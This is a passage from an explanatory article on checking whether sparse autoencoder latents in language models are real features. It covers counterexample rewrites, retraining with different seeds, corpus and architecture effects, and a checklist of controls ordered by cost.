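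Suppose a and b are both 1, g spreads over 100 directions, and α is 0.4. The word's coefficient falls from 1 to 0.8. The coefficients for the other part are typically about 0.1, so nearly all of them fall below the cutoff of 0.2. The autoencoder keeps 64 per cent of the squared length of the word's component but only about 1 per cent of the other part's. Autoencoders that keep a fixed number of coefficients have a similar problem, because one with a limit of 32 can't use 100 latents for a single activation.

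The calculation shows how a dictionary could keep the word but lose the reasoning, even when it contains all the right directions. A real dictionary could avoid some of this loss by learning latents for common combinations of those directions, so the calculation doesn't establish that the loss occurred in the tested models.

### Rewriting without changing the meaning

Some latents did not respond to inserted words, and these are the best remaining candidates for reasoning features. Ma and colleagues tested 248 of them with Gemini 3 Pro, a language model from Google. Gemini proposed what each latent detects, then wrote passages intended to show that the latent does not detect reasoning. Some passages contained no reasoning but were meant to activate the latent. Others reworded the reasoning passages that activated it most strongly, keeping their meaning.

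A passage without reasoning counted as a counterexample if it reached more than half of the latent's highest activation on reasoning text. A rewritten reasoning passage counted if its activation fell below 5 per cent of that maximum. Gemini had up to ten rounds, with five attempts at each kind of counterexample per round, and could stop once it had three of each. It then judged the latent on all the evidence. It rejected all 248 latents as reasoning features, 236 of them with high confidence.

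One latent in Gemma 3 4B was active when the model worked out how to share bananas or sweets between friends. It was also active on "First, I need to determine if the car tires are properly inflated." It was nearly inactive on Gemini's rewrite of the banana problem, which described the same division impersonally. Gemini concluded that the latent detects a first-person style of planning.

The rewrites are good evidence that this latent doesn't track the arithmetic itself, but weaker evidence that it has nothing to do with reasoning. Someone who checks a car's tyres step by step is arguably reasoning, and turning a train of thought into a summary removes the planning along with the word "I". A latent for deciding what to do next could produce the same results.

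The test is also hard to pass, because three false alarms in up to 50 attempts are enough to count against a latent. Running it on latents with an undisputed meaning, such as one for a particular city, would show how often it rejects good features. Ma and colleagues limit their conclusion to single latents chosen by the usual comparison. The model may still represent reasoning through many latents together, or through latents that combine typical words with something more.

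They also amplified three latents in Gemma 3 12B to twice their usual maximum and tested the model on difficult mathematics and science questions. Accuracy fell in five of the six cases and stayed the same in the other. This adds little, since amplifying a latent that much can damage a model whatever the latent represents.

To test a latent labeled "legal obligations", a researcher could insert "shall" into recipes and rewrite contract clauses in everyday language. "The tenant has to pay by Friday" still describes an obligation. If the latent doesn't activate on that sentence but does activate on "the soup shall simmer", the researcher should describe it as a latent for legal wording.

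### Training again with another seed

A latent may pass all these tests and still not reappear when the autoencoder is retrained. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* reports that only 30 per cent of latents recurred with another seed in the Llama 3 8B comparison mentioned earlier. For Pythia-160M, two dictionaries of 32,768 latents shared 42 per cent, counting only latents whose encoder and decoder directions both matched. Across nine Pythia dictionaries, about 35 per cent of the latents in each had no match in any of the others.

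Some of the unmatched latents have convincing descriptions. In one Pythia dictionary, the description of a latent for the formal wording of disclaimers, licences and court documents scored 0.91. Its partner in the second dictionary was a latent for punctuation and short connecting words, and the cosine between the two was just 0.27. The researchers chose this pair to show the contrast clearly, so it isn't typical, but two people who each had one of these dictionaries could easily have disagreed about whether the model has a feature for legal language.

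Larger dictionaries and those with more active latents overlapped less, while longer training increased the overlap. Autoencoders with a coefficient penalty overlapped more than TopK ones. A shared seed can also affect comparisons between public dictionaries. Google DeepMind's researchers said that every Gemma Scope autoencoder started from the same seed, so two of them may match partly for that reason.

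Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, measured the effect for individual latents. They trained 96 TopK dictionaries of 16,384 latents on one layer of GPT-2, then estimated for each latent

probability of reappearing = (other dictionaries with a matching latent) / 95

The average was about 0.75, much higher than the figures above. Smaller dictionaries and a matching rule that required only similar decoder directions may explain part of the difference. Most latents appeared in nearly every run, a smaller group appeared in almost none, and relatively few were in between.

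Gerasimov and colleagues call a latent stable if it reappears at least 95 per cent of the time and unstable if it reappears at most 5 per cent of the time. Stable latents were active on an average of 0.44 per cent of tokens, and unstable ones on 0.18 per cent. A "substring" was mentioned in 39 per cent of the descriptions of unstable latents and 11 per cent of those of stable latents. Many unstable latents therefore appear to respond to fragments of words.

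Removing unstable latents also harmed the reconstructions and the model's predictions much less than removing stable ones. This was true even though the researchers removed four unstable latents for every stable one, to make up for the unstable latents' lower frequency. The result seems to conflict with Delisle and Tan's finding that the highest-ranked latents in GPT-2 rarely recur. But those latents make up a very small part of a dictionary, and the two studies may also have treated massive activations differently. A researcher who studies only the top of a ranking shouldn't assume that important latents are stable.

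### Different latents in the same subspace

Two runs can have no matching latents and still cover the same part of the activation space. For example, if some activations lie in a plane, one run might learn latents that point at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, and another might learn latents at 60, 180 and 300 degrees. Either set can reconstruct any point in the plane, but each latent is 60 degrees from its nearest counterpart, a cosine of 0.5, so none of them match.

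Gerasimov and colleagues found evidence of this on a larger scale. The unstable latents in each dictionary were concentrated in fewer dimensions than the stable ones and covered a similar space from run to run. A classifier trained on one dictionary could predict whether a latent was unstable from its direction, and it worked about as well on dictionaries from other seeds. In an artificial example with known features, the autoencoders recovered the right subspace but not the individual features. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) also predicts that such subspaces will be more consistent across seeds than single directions.

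The subspace of the unstable latents is still large. By the study's measure, they effectively occupied 59 to 65 per cent of the available dimensions, compared with 80 to 81 per cent for the stable latents. Two random subspaces of that size would overlap a lot, so overlap alone would be weak evidence. The classifier's success on other seeds is stronger evidence.

If the legal latent is missing from a second run, the researcher can check whether a few latents in the new dictionary together reconstruct its direction. If they do, she has evidence of a legal region in the activations, but she no longer has a good reason to treat her original latent as a unit the model itself uses.

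### Separating the corpus from the seed

Seeds also complicate any claim about the effect of a corpus. Suppose the researcher trains one dictionary on recipes and another on contracts, and they share 34 per cent of their latents. She can't attribute the other 66 per cent to the text alone, because two dictionaries trained on the same recipes with different seeds would also differ.

She needs at least two seeds for each corpus. With two, she can make one comparison within each corpus and four between the corpora. The table shows two possible outcomes, with invented numbers.

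| Dictionaries compared | If the corpus matters | If it hardly matters |
|---|---|---|
| Recipes 1 and recipes 2 | 55% | 55% |
| Contracts 1 and contracts 2 | 59% | 59% |
| Recipes 1 and contracts 1 | 33% | 54% |
| Recipes 1 and contracts 2 | 36% | 58% |
| Recipes 2 and contracts 1 | 35% | 55% |
| Recipes 2 and contracts 2 | 32% | 57% |

The corpus effect is the average overlap within a corpus minus the average overlap between corpora. It is 57 − 34 = 23 points in the first case and 57 − 56 = 1 point in the second. In the second case, a researcher with one seed per corpus might have concluded that over 40 per cent of the latents depend on the text.

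Two seeds per corpus are enough for an estimate but not for a significance test. Four dictionaries can form two pairs in only three ways, so the true grouping would give the largest effect by chance one time in three. With four seeds per corpus, the eight dictionaries can form two equal groups in 35 ways, and the chance falls to about 3 per cent.

A single latent can seem to depend on the corpus by chance. If a legal latent appears in half of all runs regardless of the corpus, it will appear in both contract dictionaries and neither recipe dictionary 1 time in 16. About 60 of 1,000 such latents would show this pattern. The researcher should therefore choose the latent using one set of runs and test the corpus effect on new ones.

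A small independent study from 2025 made such comparisons for one layer of GPT-2 small, using dictionaries of 12,288 latents. It counted a latent as matched if the other dictionary contained any latent with a similar enough decoder direction. TinyStories is a collection of simple children's stories, and the other sources are broad collections of mostly web text.

| What differed | Matching latents |
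|---|---|
| Seed only, OpenWebText | 55% |
| Seed only, TinyStories | 56% |
| The Pile or RedPajama | 29% |
| OpenWebText or RedPajama | 24% |
| OpenWebText or TinyStories | 15% |
| TinyStories or RedPajama | 6% |

Changing the text reduced the overlap far more than changing the seed, even between two broad collections. The dictionaries for different texts also shared a seed, which would tend to raise their overlap, so the effect of the text may be larger than measured. This makes seed noise a less likely explanation for corpus effects in general, such as the one Kissane and colleagues reported for refusal. It doesn't show that their refusal latent would reappear with another seed.

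The study covers only one small model and repeats seeds for just two of the four sources. Its dictionaries may have needed more training, since in an informal check only about 70 per cent of latents matched between 100 million and 400 million training tokens. The dictionaries also reconstructed activations from one another's texts reasonably well, so they may have covered much of the same space with different latents. To show that one corpus reveals concepts the other misses, researchers need to test for those concepts as well as count matching latents.

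### Architecture and stability

The type of autoencoder also affects which features are found. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) shows that each type works best for concepts arranged in a particular way in activation space. A ReLU or JumpReLU latent is active everywhere on one side of a flat boundary, so it can separate strongly legal text from everything else, but it can't isolate a middle range along the same direction, such as mildly legal text. A TopK latent is active only when its value is among the k largest, which allows more flexible boundaries. But TopK uses the same number of latents for every activation, so it suits concepts that all need about the same number of dimensions. If one concept lies along a line and another fills a large subspace, a single k will probably be wrong for one of them.

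Hindupur and colleagues report that existing autoencoders miss concepts that violate these assumptions, and that an autoencoder designed for both situations can recover some of them. A feature missing from a TopK dictionary may therefore appear in another type of dictionary even when the text is the same.

Comparisons between architectures also need a seed baseline. In the GPT-2 comparison, switching between three types of autoencoder gave overlaps of 54 to 60 per cent on OpenWebText, about the same as changing the seed. On TinyStories, switching types gave overlaps of 43 to 45 per cent, compared with 56 per cent for changing the seed, so the architecture made a visible difference there.

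Researchers have tried to make dictionaries more stable, for example by tying latents to data examples or combining several runs. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled latents from many seeds, removed near-duplicates, and initialized a new dictionary with those most likely to reappear. After brief further training, it reconstructed activations almost as well as an ordinary dictionary and was competitive on standard benchmarks. This training also moved some latents towards less reproducible directions, which suggests those directions help with reconstruction.

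Stability is useful if the researcher wants others to find the same latent. But all the pooled dictionaries were trained on the same text, so any bias from that text recurs in every run. If the training text is recipes and none mentions indemnity, no dictionary will learn a latent for it, even across 96 seeds. Selecting stable latents could even strengthen the bias towards common concepts, since stable latents are active more often.

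### A checklist in order of cost

The researcher can begin with controls that reuse the model and dictionary she already has, and train new ones only if the finding passes them. She needs only the controls that bear on her claim. For example, she needs the random-weight model if she claims that the model learned the concept of a contract, but not if she presents the latent only as a useful detector for contracts.

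| Control | Question it answers | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Random labels for the words | Could the probe have memorised almost any labels? | One more probe; usually minutes |
| 2. Typical words in unrelated text | Are a few words enough to activate the latent? | About an hour on one GPU for 100 latents in the reasoning study |
| 3. Rewrites and counterexamples | Does the latent follow the meaning or the wording? | About two more hours for up to 20 latents, plus a person to check the texts |
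| 4. Examples in which label and confounder disagree | Which of the two does the probe detect? | New labelled examples for each confounder |
| 5. A transfer matrix | Does the probe work on data from other sources? | A labelled dataset from each source |
| 6. Resampled and reworded prompts | Would other prompts give the same circuit? | One more circuit search for each set |
| 7. A second seed on the same text | Does the latent reappear by itself or only as part of a subspace? | One more dictionary; the activations can stay the same |
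| 8. A model with random weights | Could the text and the network's design produce the result without learning? | New activations and one more dictionary |
| 9. Two corpora with several seeds each | Does the corpus effect exceed the seed effect? | At least four dictionaries, or eight for a basic significance test |
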